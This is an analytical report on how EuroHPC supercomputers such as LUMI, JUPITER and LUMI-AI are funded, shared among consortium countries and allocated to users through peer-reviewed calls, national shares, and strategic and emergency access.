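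Residual value = EU contribution to the purchase × (1 − age in years ÷ 5)

If the EU paid €200 million towards a high-end machine, the residual value would be €80 million after three years and nothing after five. EuroHPC cannot normally transfer such a machine before it is five years old, so the host would get it for free under this default formula. The host would then have to pay all the running costs, but it should also get all the computing time, because EuroHPC's rules on sharing time apply only to machines that EuroHPC fully or partly owns.

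If JUPITER passed its acceptance test around the time of its inauguration, EuroHPC could transfer it to Jülich from about September 2030, a year before its expected six years of operation end.

Later machines may be worth more when their ownership is transferred, because EuroHPC is due to close at the end of 2033 and the minimum periods do not apply when it winds up. In justified cases, EuroHPC can still launch tenders until the end of 2028. JUPITER took 32 months from tender to inauguration. At that pace, a machine tendered in December 2028 would start in August 2031 and be less than two and a half years old when EuroHPC closed. Under the default formula, a host that took it over would owe slightly more than half of what the EU had paid towards the purchase.

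## How the LUMI countries turn contributions into computing time

LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer at Kajaani in Finland, has eleven countries in its hosting consortium: Finland, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time, and the eleven countries divide the other half according to what each has paid. Under the rules in LUMI's *Resource allocation*, each country treats its share as an extension of its national resources and hands it out as it sees fit. The size of each share depends heavily on which costs the members count.

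### How the consortium formed

The Kajaani centre belongs to CSC, a non-profit company owned by the Finnish state and Finnish universities. When the European Commission announced its plans for EuroHPC in 2017, CSC's managing director, Kimmo Koski, was already looking for foreign partners. Thomas Schulthess, who directs the Swiss national supercomputing centre, planned to put about half of Switzerland's EuroHPC money into the Finnish project. In an interview for SwissCore's *LUMI*, he recalled a snowball effect after Switzerland joined, with Norway, Sweden and Denmark coming next, then Belgium, Poland, Estonia and Czechia, and finally Iceland.

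Kajaani was an attractive site because it has hydropower and a cold climate, and CSC can sell the machine's waste heat to the town. According to SwissCore, the cooling and the heat sales cut energy costs by up to 40%. Smaller partners were attracted mainly by the machine's scale. In *One of the world's most powerful supercomputers, LUMI* (2020), the Flemish Supercomputer Center (VSC) expected Flanders' €3.5 million contribution to at least double the region's computing capacity for five years.

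### What LUMI cost

Published figures for LUMI's cost range from €144.5 million to €207 million, mostly because they cover different things. The lowest figure is the price of the purchase contract. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU invests a further €144.5 million in world-class supercomputers* presents this amount as EU money, although the consortium countries bear half the cost of the project. SwissCore wrongly gives the same figure as the total budget.

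The total is just over €202 million, half from the EU and half from the consortium, according to a presentation by CSC's Ory (2025) and Computer Weekly's *The inauguration of LUMI*. The remaining €58 million or so presumably pays mostly for running the machine. The highest figure comes from *CSC* by Castrén & Snellman, a law firm that advised CSC. It dates from when the consortium had nine members, so it is probably an earlier estimate.

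### The share formula

A country's share of the machine follows from three numbers:

National share = (1 − Union share) × country's contribution ÷ all national contributions

For LUMI, the Union share is 50% and the national contributions add up to about €101 million. Switzerland promised up to €10 million, according to HPCwire's *Switzerland Contributing to One of the Most Competitive Supercomputers in the World* (2019). If it paid the full amount, its share is:

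0.5 × 10 ÷ 101 = 4.95%

The formula matches SwissCore's report that Swiss researchers can use 5% of LUMI. If the members counted only the purchase price, national contributions would be about €72 million and Switzerland would get 6.9%. The members must therefore be dividing the time according to each country's share of the total cost, including operation.

*LUMI as a national resource* (Karlsson, 2021) put Sweden's share of the machine at 3.5%. That share implies a Swedish contribution of 0.035 × 101 ÷ 0.5, or about €7.1 million.

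LUMI names the consortium's members on its website but does not list their contributions. For five of them, other published figures allow at least an estimate:

| Country | Contribution | Share of LUMI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Over €10 million | Over 5% | VSC calls it the most important partner after Finland, so it presumably paid more than Switzerland |
| Switzerland | Up to €10 million | 5% | Both figures published |
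| Sweden | About €7 million | 3.5% in 2021 | Contribution calculated from the share |
| Czechia | About €5 million | About 2.5% | Both calculated from the Czech allowance of GPU-hours |
| Norway | About €4 million | About 2% | Contribution calculated from the share |

The Norwegian share comes from *Introduction to LUMI* (2022), a set of training slides. The Czech estimate uses IT4Innovations' *Europe's most powerful supercomputer is fully available*, which gives Czechia's share as more than 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. LUMI had 10,240 GPUs at the time, which would have provided 89.7 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously. Czechia's 2.2 million is about 2.5% of that total.

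Under the formula, a country's share of LUMI's computing time equals its share of the total cost, as long as the EU's share of the time also equals its share of the cost. Switzerland paid about 5% of the €202 million and gets about 5% of the time.

### From percentages to hours

All the members' jobs join the same queues and can run on any suitable hardware. Each member receives separate allowances of GPU-hours, CPU-hours and storage, which is measured in terabyte-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor for an hour. The allowances need to be separate because a climate model may need mainly CPUs, while an AI team needs GPUs and a lot of disk space. Rates can also differ within an allowance. LUMI's fast flash storage uses up the storage allowance at ten times the standard rate, according to NAISS, which runs supercomputing for Swedish researchers.

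Sweden's first allowance shows how a country's percentage share is converted into computing hours. In early 2022 LUMI's CPU section had 196,608 processor cores, and 3.5% of that is about 6,900. Karlsson told Swedish researchers to expect the equivalent of about 7,000 cores, or 4.8 million core-hours a month. This is about 5% less than 7,000 cores would deliver running continuously, probably to allow for maintenance and idle time.

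Each country then divides its allowance among projects:

- **Sweden** uses its existing national allocation committee. Karlsson planned to add foreign reviewers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest in a small research community.
- **Norway** allocates its quota through the same committee and the same twice-yearly calls as its domestic machines, according to Sigma2's *EuroHPC*.
- **Czechia** holds three competitions a year, according to IT4Innovations.
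- **Poland** offers one-month test grants all year and larger grants, lasting up to a year, in two annual rounds. Maj and Ciżnicki (2025), in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers*, count 42 awards in the first six regular rounds.

In the Polish round of spring 2025, Cyfronet, the Kraków computing centre that represents Poland in the consortium, let a project request up to 1 million GPU-hours, 20 million CPU-hours and 10 million terabyte-hours. A million GPU-hours is equivalent to 114 GPUs running for a year and is nearly half the Czech annual allowance, so a country with a small share could support only a few projects of that size.

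Maj and Ciżnicki consider the national route quicker than applying to EuroHPC for part of the Union share, but the advantage looks small for large projects. The Polish round closed on 10 March and gave winners access from 24 June, three and a half months later, while EuroHPC's regular call promises access within four months. A more important benefit of membership is that researchers in a consortium country can apply for both the national share and the Union share, whereas those elsewhere can apply only for the Union share.

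A system called Puhuri connects the national allocation offices to the machine. A country enters its decisions in its own portal, Puhuri passes them to LUMI, and LUMI sends back figures on actual use. This lets each government keep its own application system while CSC deals with one set of accounts. The University of Tartu in Estonia operates Puhuri, so the host depends on a small partner for this service. The Nordic e-Infrastructure Collaboration, which coordinates computing projects among the Nordic countries, helped to fund it.

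LUMI also reserves a "director's share" of computing time for simulations too urgent to wait for a call, such as work on national or EU security or on a pandemic. CSC can grant this time case by case, which makes it the main exception to the rule that countries receive time according to their contributions.

### Who runs the consortium

The LUMI Strategic Committee, chaired by CSC's Koski, decides whether to admit new members. Each country has one representative on it and usually a deputy. A smaller Operational Management Board, also with a Finnish chair, has members from Switzerland, the Netherlands, Czechia and Estonia. The partners are various public bodies. For example, the Swedish Research Council represents Sweden, and a university represents Iceland. Because LUMI's governance is separate from EuroHPC's, Switzerland kept its place in LUMI after losing its seat on EuroHPC's Governing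 Board in 2021.

The partners also contribute staff. According to Ory, each one provides a full-time specialist for the user support team, which runs the help desk, trains users and maintains software. This obligation is the same whatever a country's share of the machine, so it is a greater burden for Iceland than for Finland, but it gives every member someone who knows LUMI well.

### The late arrival of the Netherlands

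The Netherlands was considering membership in June 2019, according to HPCwire, but it joined only after LUMI was fully operational. The Strategic Committee approved it as the eleventh member, and Dutch researchers gained access in 2024. SURF, the Dutch universities' IT cooperative, handled 25 requests for time on LUMI that year, compared with 992 for the national supercomputer.

A late member's money does not automatically add hardware. If the contribution increases the national total, the formula reduces every other member's percentage. An existing member could instead give up part of its own share, which would leave the other members' shares unchanged. LUMI announced that the Netherlands would have a national share but did not give its size or price.

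Sweden's figures suggest that its share shrank somewhat as the consortium grew. NAISS put the share at about 3.5% when there were ten members. With eleven, it is just over 3%, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Large-scale computational resources*. If the exact share is now 3.1% or 3.2% and Sweden paid nothing more, total national contributions must have grown by roughly €10 million to €13 million. That is a plausible Dutch payment, but the change could have another cause. The rounding alone makes the estimate weak.

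A country's percentage of LUMI can shrink without reducing its computing time, because the machine grew from 10,240 GPUs in early 2023 to 11,912 by May 2025. Sweden's 3.5% of the original machine was equivalent to about 358 GPUs, and its 3.1% of the larger one is equivalent to about 369. Sweden therefore appears to have lost little or no computing time, whether or not Dutch money paid for the extra GPUs.

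### LUMI-AI and the question of the denominator

LUMI-AI, which EuroHPC ordered on 31 August 2026, will follow the same principle with six countries instead of eleven. EuroHPC and the consortium will allocate computing time in line with their investments. The €387.8 million contract covers buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer*. The wider LUMI AI Factory programme, which also includes a service centre for users and an experimental quantum computer, has a budget of about €612.8 million.

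Ory lists the contributions to the programme. The shares below assume that the consortium divides the computing time by these amounts:

| Contributor | Contribution (€ million) | Share of LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 306.4 | 50.0% |
| Finland | 250.0 | 40.8% |
| Norway | 20.4 | 3.3% |
| Czechia | 11.0 | 1.8% |
| Denmark | 10.0 | 1.6% |
| Poland | 10.0 | 1.6% |
| Estonia | 5.0 | 0.8% |

Sigma2 puts Norway's share at "just over 3 per cent of the machine". This matches Norway's €20.4 million contribution divided by the programme's budget, which gives 3.3%. Dividing the contribution by the hardware contract gives 5.3%, which overstates the computing time Norway will receive.

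Norway intended its money for hardware. Sigma2's *A new chapter with LUMI-AI* (2024) announced NOK 215 million for the machine itself. A separate NOK 30 million from the Research Council of Norway, which EuroHPC would double, was for Norwegian support services. But someone must also pay for the machine's electricity and staff, and the programme's budget presumably includes those costs.

The choice of denominator therefore affects how computing time is split between the host and its partners. If the consortium counted only the hardware contract, and the five smaller partners' €56.4 million all went towards it, those partners would together get 14.5% of the machine and Finland would get 35.5%. With the whole programme as the denominator, they get 9.2% and Finland gets 40.8%. The broader basis is fairer to a host that pays the running costs, as long as everyone can check those costs. Including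 spending that produces no computing time, such as advice to companies, is harder to justify.

LUMI-AI should have ten times LUMI's AI capacity and nearly twice its capacity for traditional scientific computing. Norway is paying about five times as much as it did for LUMI, by the estimate above, and should get almost 17 times as much AI capacity but only slightly more than three times as much traditional capacity. Each euro will therefore buy Norwegian climate modellers less computing than it did in the first consortium, and AI researchers much more.

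Finland is by far the largest of the six national partners in LUMI-AI, paying 82% of the national contributions. If votes are proportional to the contributions in the table, Finland alone can block a tender for the machine, because a tender needs 75% of the votes and the EU and the other five partners together have only 59%.

### Why five LUMI countries stayed out

Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland belong to the LUMI consortium but not to the LUMI-AI consortium. None of them seems to have publicly explained why, and the likely reasons differ by country.

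The Swedish Research Council's *Sweden is establishing an AI factory with the support of EuroHPC JU* (2024) reports that EuroHPC selected Sweden's own AI Factory, Mimer, in December 2024, in the same round as LUMI-AI. The Netherlands later secured an AI Factory in Groningen. Techzine's *The Netherlands to get AI factory thanks to €70 million from Europe* puts the Dutch government's contribution at €70 million and the region's at €60 million. The combined €130 million is more than twice what all five of Finland's partners are paying for LUMI-AI, but it gives the Dutch a machine in their own country, along with the jobs and expertise that come with it.

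Belgium also wanted its own AI Factory but lost in the same round that the Netherlands won, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium misses out on European support for AI Factory*. It received an AI Factory Antenna instead, a support centre without a large new machine. The €10 million project gives Belgian users access to LUMI and JUPITER, according to Belnet's *AI Factory Antenna connects Belgian organisations to European AI infrastructure*. Switzerland was not a member of EuroHPC when the LUMI-AI consortium formed, which may have kept it out. Iceland's reasons for not joining are unclear.

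Having a national AI Factory cannot fully explain why five LUMI countries are outside the LUMI-AI consortium, because Czechia and Poland won their own and still belong to it. However, they had committed to LUMI-AI before they won the later round, and their contributions are modest. Estonia, which has no comparable machine at home, has a clearer motive for joining. UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026) presents membership as a way to keep the access its researchers already have. When LUMI retires, the five countries outside the new consortium will lose their guaranteed time at Kajaani, although their researchers may still compete for the Union share of LUMI-AI.

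### The other consortia

LUMI has more backers than any other large EuroHPC machine. Italy leads a group of six for Leonardo, with Austria, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. Spain hosts MareNostrum 5 with Portugal and Türkiye, and France is building Alice Recoque with the Netherlands and Greece. EuroHPC's rules leave each group to agree on how to divide the national share, so LUMI's members chose their own formula.

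Some countries belong to more than one of these groups. The Netherlands has a stake in both LUMI and Alice Recoque through SURF (EuroHPC JU, 2025), and Greece hosts Daedalus and supports both Leonardo and Alice Recoque. The five-year wait applies only to hosts, so a country can join as many consortia as it can afford. Greece and the Netherlands can therefore use machines with different chips and retirement dates.

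Leonardo's consortium is also shrinking as it moves to AI hardware. Only Slovenia and Austria are partners in Italy's new AI machine, while Greece, like Sweden, won an AI Factory of its own in December 2024. The MareNostrum 5 upgrade, by contrast, has kept the same three funders. EuroHPC pays up to half the cost of an AI machine, which makes it more attractive both to join a neighbour's project and to build one at home. Governments that can fund the other half seem increasingly to prefer building their own.

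## How computing time is given to users

EuroHPC awards the Union's share of computing time mainly through competitions open to researchers all over Europe. Its Governing Board adopted the first access policy on 5 March 2021, according to ENCCS (2021). PRACE, the older partnership for sharing supercomputers, helped design the policy and ran the competitions until EuroHPC took them over at the end of 2022. EuroHPC revised the policy in April 2025, when it also opened a separate call for scientific AI projects.

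### Who may apply

Eligibility depends on where users live or work. The Council of the EU requires users of machines bought after 2020 to be in an EU member state or a country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. For the first machines, the relevant association is with Horizon 2020, the research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. British researchers can therefore apply for time on several of the older machines, as EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* confirms. Researchers elsewhere can take part if a European partner leads the project. The Governing Board can also admit users from any country or international organisation if this serves the EU's interests.

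Universities, public authorities and companies can all apply, but the project leader's job contract must run for more than three months after the computing time ends, according to EuroHPC JU's *What's Next in European Supercomputing* (2023). For a one-year award that starts four months after the deadline, the leader needs at least 19 months left on their contract when applying. This excludes many junior researchers, who often work on contracts of two or three years.

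### The access modes

EuroHPC counts computing time in node hours. On LUMI's GPU section, where each node has four GPUs, a node hour equals four GPU-hours. Applicants can submit a proposal at any time, but EuroHPC evaluates them only after fixed cut-off dates. EuroHPC has five access modes for research. Companies that develop AI can use separate, faster modes through the AI Factories.

The sizes and durations below come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025):

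| Mode | Purpose | Size in node hours | Duration | Cut-offs in 2026 | Maximum wait after cut-off | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how a program performs | 200–2,500 | 2–3 months | Monthly | 2 weeks | No |
| Development | Writing and improving programs | 800–4,500 | 6–12 months | Monthly | 2 weeks | No |
| AI for Science | Research that uses or develops AI models | 20,000–90,000 | 6 months | Six, from 27 February to 11 December | 1 month | Yes |
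| Regular | Large research projects | 20,000–1,800,000 | 12 months | 30 March, 4 September | 4 months | Yes |
| Extreme Scale | Very large projects with high potential impact | 100,000–3,000,000 | 12 months | 27 April, 19 October | 6 months | Yes |

The April date for Extreme Scale comes from LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call*, while IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* gives 4 May.

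Benchmark and Development projects receive a fixed amount of computing time, which varies by machine. They only have to be technically feasible. In the Regular and Extreme Scale modes, applicants from universities, industry and public administration have separate tracks.

AI for Science is open to researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects. It can receive up to 25% of EuroHPC's share of the computing time (ADR Association, 2025). Proposals need good reviews here too, but EuroHPC awards time to them in the order they arrive (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

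### From application to running job

According to a guide from the University of Stuttgart, a proposal for a year of Regular Access requires detailed knowledge of the program's algorithms and how they perform in parallel. Reviewers need to know how well the program scales. A program that runs almost twice as fast on 200 nodes as on 100 makes good use of the extra nodes, while one that runs only 10% faster wastes most of the added capacity.

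The group therefore starts with a test, the route that EuroCC Greece's *Want to get 100x more CPU/GPU power?* suggests to new users. It applies for Benchmark Access by 1 December 2025 and can start measuring in mid-December. It then has until 30 March 2026 to write the full proposal, which goes through these steps:

1. EuroHPC checks that the application is complete and the group is eligible.
2. The computing centre that runs the requested machine checks whether the program will work there and whether the requested hours are realistic.
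3. External scientists judge the proposal's excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the work plan.
4. The Access Resource Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers, ranks the proposals and recommends which to support.
5. The Governing Board approves the awards.

Karasek's *EuroHPC JU Access Calls* also describes panel chairs and rapporteurs, who connect the individual reviews to the committee's discussion. The board's decision on the twelfth Regular round, presumably the one that closed in March, appeared on 27 July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. If so, the group waited almost eight months from its first application to the final result.

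A group that receives an award needs an account before it can run anything. On Vega in Slovenia, for example, users must return a data protection agreement and send a cryptographic key for logging in, according to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*. Support staff then set up the account. The group submits each job to a queue, stating how many nodes it needs and for how long, and scheduling software starts the job when enough nodes are free.

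When a project ends, Vega users have up to a month to copy their data but cannot run any more jobs. All project leaders must send EuroHPC a final report within three months. A Regular or Extreme Scale project can get one extension of up to three months and 20% of its original hours, according to Maj and Ciżnicki. Research that needs several years of computing time must compete again.

### Demand and supply

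By December 2025, EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). The average award was about 62,000 node hours, enough to run seven nodes for a year. This average combines small tests with very large simulations, and GPU nodes with much less powerful CPU nodes. The totals leave out rejected applications and the hours applicants requested, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them.

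EuroHPC acknowledges that computing time is scarce. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026) describes the calls as "highly competitive", and parts of some machines may be unavailable to AI for Science applicants because of high demand.

The hours on offer show how few large GPU projects a round can support. IT4Innovations listed them in late 2025, apparently for Regular Access. The last column divides the hours on offer by the smallest permitted request:

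| GPU section | Node hours on offer | Minimum per project | Maximum per project | Most projects possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 527,040 | 25,000 | 220,000 | 21 |
| Leonardo | 342,092 | 25,000 | 220,000 | 13 |
| LUMI | 309,181 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 15 |
| MeluXina | 149,729 | 25,000 | – | 5 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 |
| Karolina | 93,500 | 25,000 | – | 3 |
| Vega | 48,060 | 25,000 | – | 1 |
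| Deucalion | 37,840 | 25,000 | – | 1 |
| Total | 1,607,442 | | | 64 |

At most 64 projects across Europe could get GPU time in such a round, even if each asked for the minimum. Two projects asking for the maximum would use up almost all the GPU time on LUMI. CPU time is easier to get, because the CPU sections offered about 12.6 million node hours, enough for about 200 projects at the minimum request of 60,000.

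GPU time for Regular projects is scarce partly because of policy. LUMI has almost 3,000 GPU nodes, so the Union's share of them comes to about 6.5 million node hours every six months if they run continuously. The 309,181 hours on offer were less than 5% of this. Maintenance and idle time take up some of the rest, but most of it presumably goes to the other access modes, including those for AI companies.

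### Peer review and its delays

*EuroHPC Peer-Review Platform* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) defends peer review as a way to give "open, fair, and unbiased access". If governments divided up the Union share themselves, each would have a reason to favour its own universities. Under peer review, a strong group from a country that has not paid for any machine can win time on JUPITER. The technical check also keeps inefficient programs from wasting expensive hours.

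An interim evaluation, quoted in a Council of the European Union document, found EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building its infrastructure and giving European users access to it. This finding concerns access in general and does not show whether the reviews take too long.

EuroHPC has not always met its own time limits. In EuroHPC JU's (2025) timetable for that year, Regular projects from the March round started after four and a half months and those from the September round after more than five, although the limit is four months. Delays in the Extreme Scale mode are longer. The board's decision on the eighth round, which must be the spring 2026 one, appeared on 17 November, more than six months after the cut-off. By then the October cut-off had also passed. Unless applicants got their results before publication, those rejected in spring could not use the reviewers' comments to improve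 an October proposal.

Peer review can be faster than this. AI for Science also uses expert reviewers, but its projects should start within a month. Its awards are smaller, and EuroHPC does not have to rank all the proposals against each other before making the first award. However, an adequate proposal that arrives early may get time that a better one needed a few days later. A four-month wait for proposals to be ranked is easier to justify when a single award can take almost half of a machine's available hours, as on LUMI, than it is for smaller projects.

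EuroHPC is also replacing the software it uses to manage the reviews. It invited bids in March 2026, and the board's approval of a supplier was published in November. Better software may reduce the paperwork, but EuroHPC will still have to find reviewers and wait for their assessments.

### One route or two

The national share gives some researchers a second way to apply for time on the same machine. For example, a researcher in Zurich who wants GPU time on LUMI has this option but one in Dublin does not, because Switzerland belongs to the LUMI consortium and Ireland doesn't.

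Both can apply for Regular Access by 30 March or 4 September 2026. The researcher in Zurich can also apply to CHRONOS, a Swiss call for time on LUMI's GPUs, by 18 May or 19 October. For the May deadline, technical and scientific feedback is due on 6 July, a committee meets in September, and computing time starts on 1 October, according to *Deadlines for submission* from CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre.

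The Swiss route takes four and a half months, so it is no faster than EuroHPC's. Its advantages are four deadlines a year instead of two and a different set of competitors and reviewers. EuroHPC has no say in the Swiss decision, and a project that is too small or too specialised to win a European competition may still be a national priority.

The researcher in Dublin can join a project led from a consortium country but cannot lead an application for that country's national share. So although both researchers have equal rights in EuroHPC's competitions for the Union share, the one in Dublin has less chance of using LUMI.

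### Free time in return for open results

The Council of the EU made the Union's share of computing time free for public-sector users. Companies also get free time for research funded by Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, and for projects with a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that the EU could not afford to fund. Small and medium-sized firms can get free time for their own private innovation "where appropriate".

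The largest Regular award of free computing time on LUMI's GPUs is 150,000 node hours, or 600,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed commercial price of €2 per GPU-hour, that time would cost €1.2 million.

In return, users must follow the EU's open-science rules and share the knowledge they gain. They must also acknowledge EuroHPC in publications and help publicise the results. Small firms doing private innovation are exempt from the open-science rules, presumably because a start-up would have little reason to use the machine if it had to publish its main product idea.

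A large company has no such exemption. It can use the industry track of Regular Access, but that track is for open research, so the company has to pay if it wants to keep its results private.

### Commercial use

Commercial users pay for each hour at a market price set by the Governing Board. According to ENCCS, they do not need to wait for a call for proposals or go through peer review. The income helps cover EuroHPC's operating costs.

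The Council of the EU limited commercial services to 20% of the Union's time on each machine. If the Union's share is half of the machine's time, commercial services can use at most 10% of the total. The cap protects researchers from losing time to paying customers, and charging those customers the market price prevents EuroHPC from using public money to undercut private cloud companies.

These limits may matter little at present. EuroHPC JU says access is currently free and gives no price list, which suggests that paid use is rare or that it handles paid use separately.

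### Strategic, emergency and defence use

EuroHPC can also grant time without a competition. The main beneficiary is Destination Earth, an EU project building a detailed digital model of the planet to study extreme weather and climate change. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gave it 5% of EuroHPC's time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, MeluXina and JUPITER for 2025 and 2026. This is half the time EuroHPC can set aside for projects of strategic importance to the EU. Destination Earth may also use the other half until another strategic project needs it. EuroHPC can reduce the allocation if Destination Earth does not use its hours.

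Five percent of the Union share of LUMI's GPU section is about 650,000 node hours a year, more than four times the largest Regular award. EuroHPC's Executive Director and the Commission first checked that the project was strategic. The director then assessed its technical needs, and the board approved the result. In October 2026, EuroHPC published another decision giving the project computing time in 2027 and 2028.

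The rules for emergencies give EuroHPC less discretion. If the EU asks, the Executive Director must grant direct access for urgent work on health, climate or other crises, and for cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. The Council of the EU set no limit on the hours and left the board to work out the practical conditions.

This is an exception to the rule that EuroHPC machines "shall focus on civilian applications". The rule covers the whole machine, not only the Union share, but the word "focus" makes it weaker than a ban on military work. Only the EU can request time under the exception, so a national defence ministry would have to persuade the EU to make the request or look for time in a national share. On LUMI, the ministry could also ask for urgent time from the director's share.

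### Long runs and confidential work

The rules work well for civilian research groups that need a small part of a machine and want to publish their results. They are much less suitable for a project that needs a whole machine for months, such as training a very large AI model.

Using all of LUMI's GPU nodes for 90 days would take about 6.4 million node hours. That is 43 times the largest Regular award for those nodes and more than twice the largest Extreme Scale award on any machine. On JUPITER, which has about 6,000 GPU nodes, an award of three million node hours would cover the whole machine for only three weeks. Even a project with enough hours would have to share the queue with other users. Interruptions make a long training run slower and harder to plan, but not impossible, because developers can save a model's state and continue later.

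Confidential work faces different obstacles. Applicants for large research awards must describe their plans to outside reviewers, and most must share their findings. Paying customers can avoid both requirements, but they still use machines designed mainly for open research. The EU can demand direct access for a secret defence project, which lets the project skip the competition but does not make the machine suitable for secret data.

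EuroHPC's industrial-grade supercomputers are meant for companies. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU published its board's decisions to cancel the tender for one such machine, INNOVATE, and to approve a new tender for an industrial-grade machine.

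## Disputes over what each country gets back

A country that pays into EuroHPC can hope to get back computing time for its researchers, a machine on its own soil, and contracts for its companies. Geographic return, often called *juste retour*, is the principle that these benefits should match what the country paid. EuroHPC applies it only to the national share of computing time. Competitions decide who gets the Union share, the sites and the contracts, so some countries get back much more than others. The best-documented disputes are over contracts. Tension over computing time and sites appears mainly in EuroHPC's figures and rules.

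### Who wins the Union share

By November 2024 EuroHPC had awarded 289 large projects from the Union share, with a total of 90 million node hours. Guerreiro (2024), in *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls*, breaks down applications and awards by the country where the project leader works. Small test awards are not included. The last column of this selection gives each country's part in the three largest machines running at the time, which were LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5:

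| Country | Applications | Awards | Part in the three largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 92 | 73 | Hosts Leonardo |
| Spain | 46 | 31 | Hosts MareNostrum 5 |
| Germany | 42 | 28 | None |
| Sweden | 38 | 24 | LUMI, about €7 million |
| France | 35 | 23 | None |
| Portugal | 19 | 13 | MareNostrum 5 |
| Denmark | 13 | 12 | LUMI |
| Belgium | 15 | 10 | LUMI, over €10 million |
| Norway | 9 | 8 | LUMI, about €4 million |
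| Switzerland | 8 | 8 | LUMI, up to €10 million |
| Finland | 10 | 4 | Hosts LUMI |
| Poland | 5 | 0 | LUMI |
| Czechia | 1 | 0 | LUMI, about €5 million |
| All 30 countries that applied | 427 | 289 | |

Italy, Spain, Germany, Sweden and France won 62% of the awards, close to their share of applications (59%) and of the EU's population (about 60%). Germany and France won fewer awards than their populations would suggest. Sweden, with about an eighth of Germany's population, won almost as many as Germany.

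The bigger gap is between east and west. The eleven EU members in central and eastern Europe have more than a fifth of the EU's population, but they won only 10 of the 289 awards. They sent just 26 applications, and 38% of these succeeded, compared with 70% of those from everywhere else. The low number of applications is clear, but the difference in success rates is uncertain because 26 is a small number and some applications may still have been under review.

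Part of this gap may be harmless, because researchers who can get computing time from their own government have less reason to enter a European competition. Polish researchers won 42 regular awards from their country's national share of LUMI over six rounds, and Czechia and Slovenia each host a EuroHPC machine. But Italy and Spain also have large machines, and their researchers apply often.

### Awards compared with contributions

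A country's contribution is a poor predictor of how many awards it wins. Belgium paid more for LUMI than Sweden did but won fewer than half as many awards. Finland, LUMI's host and largest national funder, won four. Countries in none of the three large consortia won 73 awards, a quarter of the total, and most of these went to Germany and France.

This is how the system should work, because a country's contribution to a machine has already bought its national share. The EU budget, to which Germany contributes the most, pays for the Union share. Germany won a tenth of the awards, so on these figures it may have more reason to complain than the small countries that put money into LUMI.

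The number of projects is only a rough measure of computing time. The 75 Extreme Scale awards averaged 840,000 node hours, about six times the average of 138,000 for the 189 Regular awards. A country with a few very large projects could therefore have received more time than one with many ordinary ones. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) gives EuroHPC's later totals but does not break them down by country. The figures also predate JUPITER, which may have changed Germany's position considerably.

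### What the Governing Board can correct

The Council of the EU requires the Governing Board to monitor how much of the Union share goes to each Participating State and each type of user. As remedies under the regulation, the board can shift computing time between categories of activity or user, for example from universities to small firms, and propose extra support to raise users' skills so that they have a fair chance of winning time.

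Neither remedy moves computing hours from Italy to Poland. The regulation lists them as examples, so the board might try something stronger, but a quota for each country would be hard to combine with peer review. It would also turn the Union share into a second national share, leaving a good research group with nowhere else to apply once its country had used up its quota.

The support measures at least address the right problem, since the countries that win least also apply least. EuroHPC funds national competence centres that advise new users in their own language. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that there were 33 of these centres and that most member states had no such contact point before EuroHPC. A separate service, EPICURE, helps improve the programs of projects that have already won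 computing time, and can also help with applications for time. The 2024 figures suggest that these efforts had not yet closed the gap in eastern Europe.

### What hosts pay

Under PRACE, the partnership that preceded EuroHPC, a host that offered more computing time got no more money and left less time for its own researchers. Hosts therefore had good reason to resist giving time away, and more so as foreign demand grew. EuroHPC addresses this by paying for the Union share in advance.

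Countries' shares of computing time depend on the total cost of ownership, but the Council of the EU's definition of that cost does not mention the building. Barcelona put MareNostrum 5 in a new 12,000-square-metre headquarters. Under this definition, a host that pays for such a building gets no extra computing time for it.

Electricity does count, but wholesale power prices more than doubled in much of Europe in 2022. A machine that draws 8 megawatts uses about 70,000 megawatt-hours a year, so a price increase of €100 per megawatt-hour adds about €7 million to its annual bill. The national funders pay for any increase beyond the EU's cap, as in the JUPITER example earlier. They should get extra computing hours in return, but those hours do not help a computing centre pay its electricity bill.

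### What hosts gain

Hosts also get benefits that the sharing formula leaves out. The centre's staff learn to install and run a machine that few people have worked with, and this experience counts in the next competition for a site. The jobs are local, and much of the spending on construction and maintenance probably is too. LUMI sells its waste heat to the town of Kajaani. Nearby companies and researchers can also get informal advice more easily, although they must apply for computing time like everyone else.

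Some governments seem to value these benefits highly. The Netherlands is paying far more for its own AI Factory than a small share of LUMI-AI would have cost. But hosting seems to be worth most to countries with good sites. The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* points out that Finland has cheap low-carbon electricity and a cold climate, which many other countries cannot copy. A country with expensive electricity takes on more risk for the same prestige.

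### Spreading machines or concentrating them

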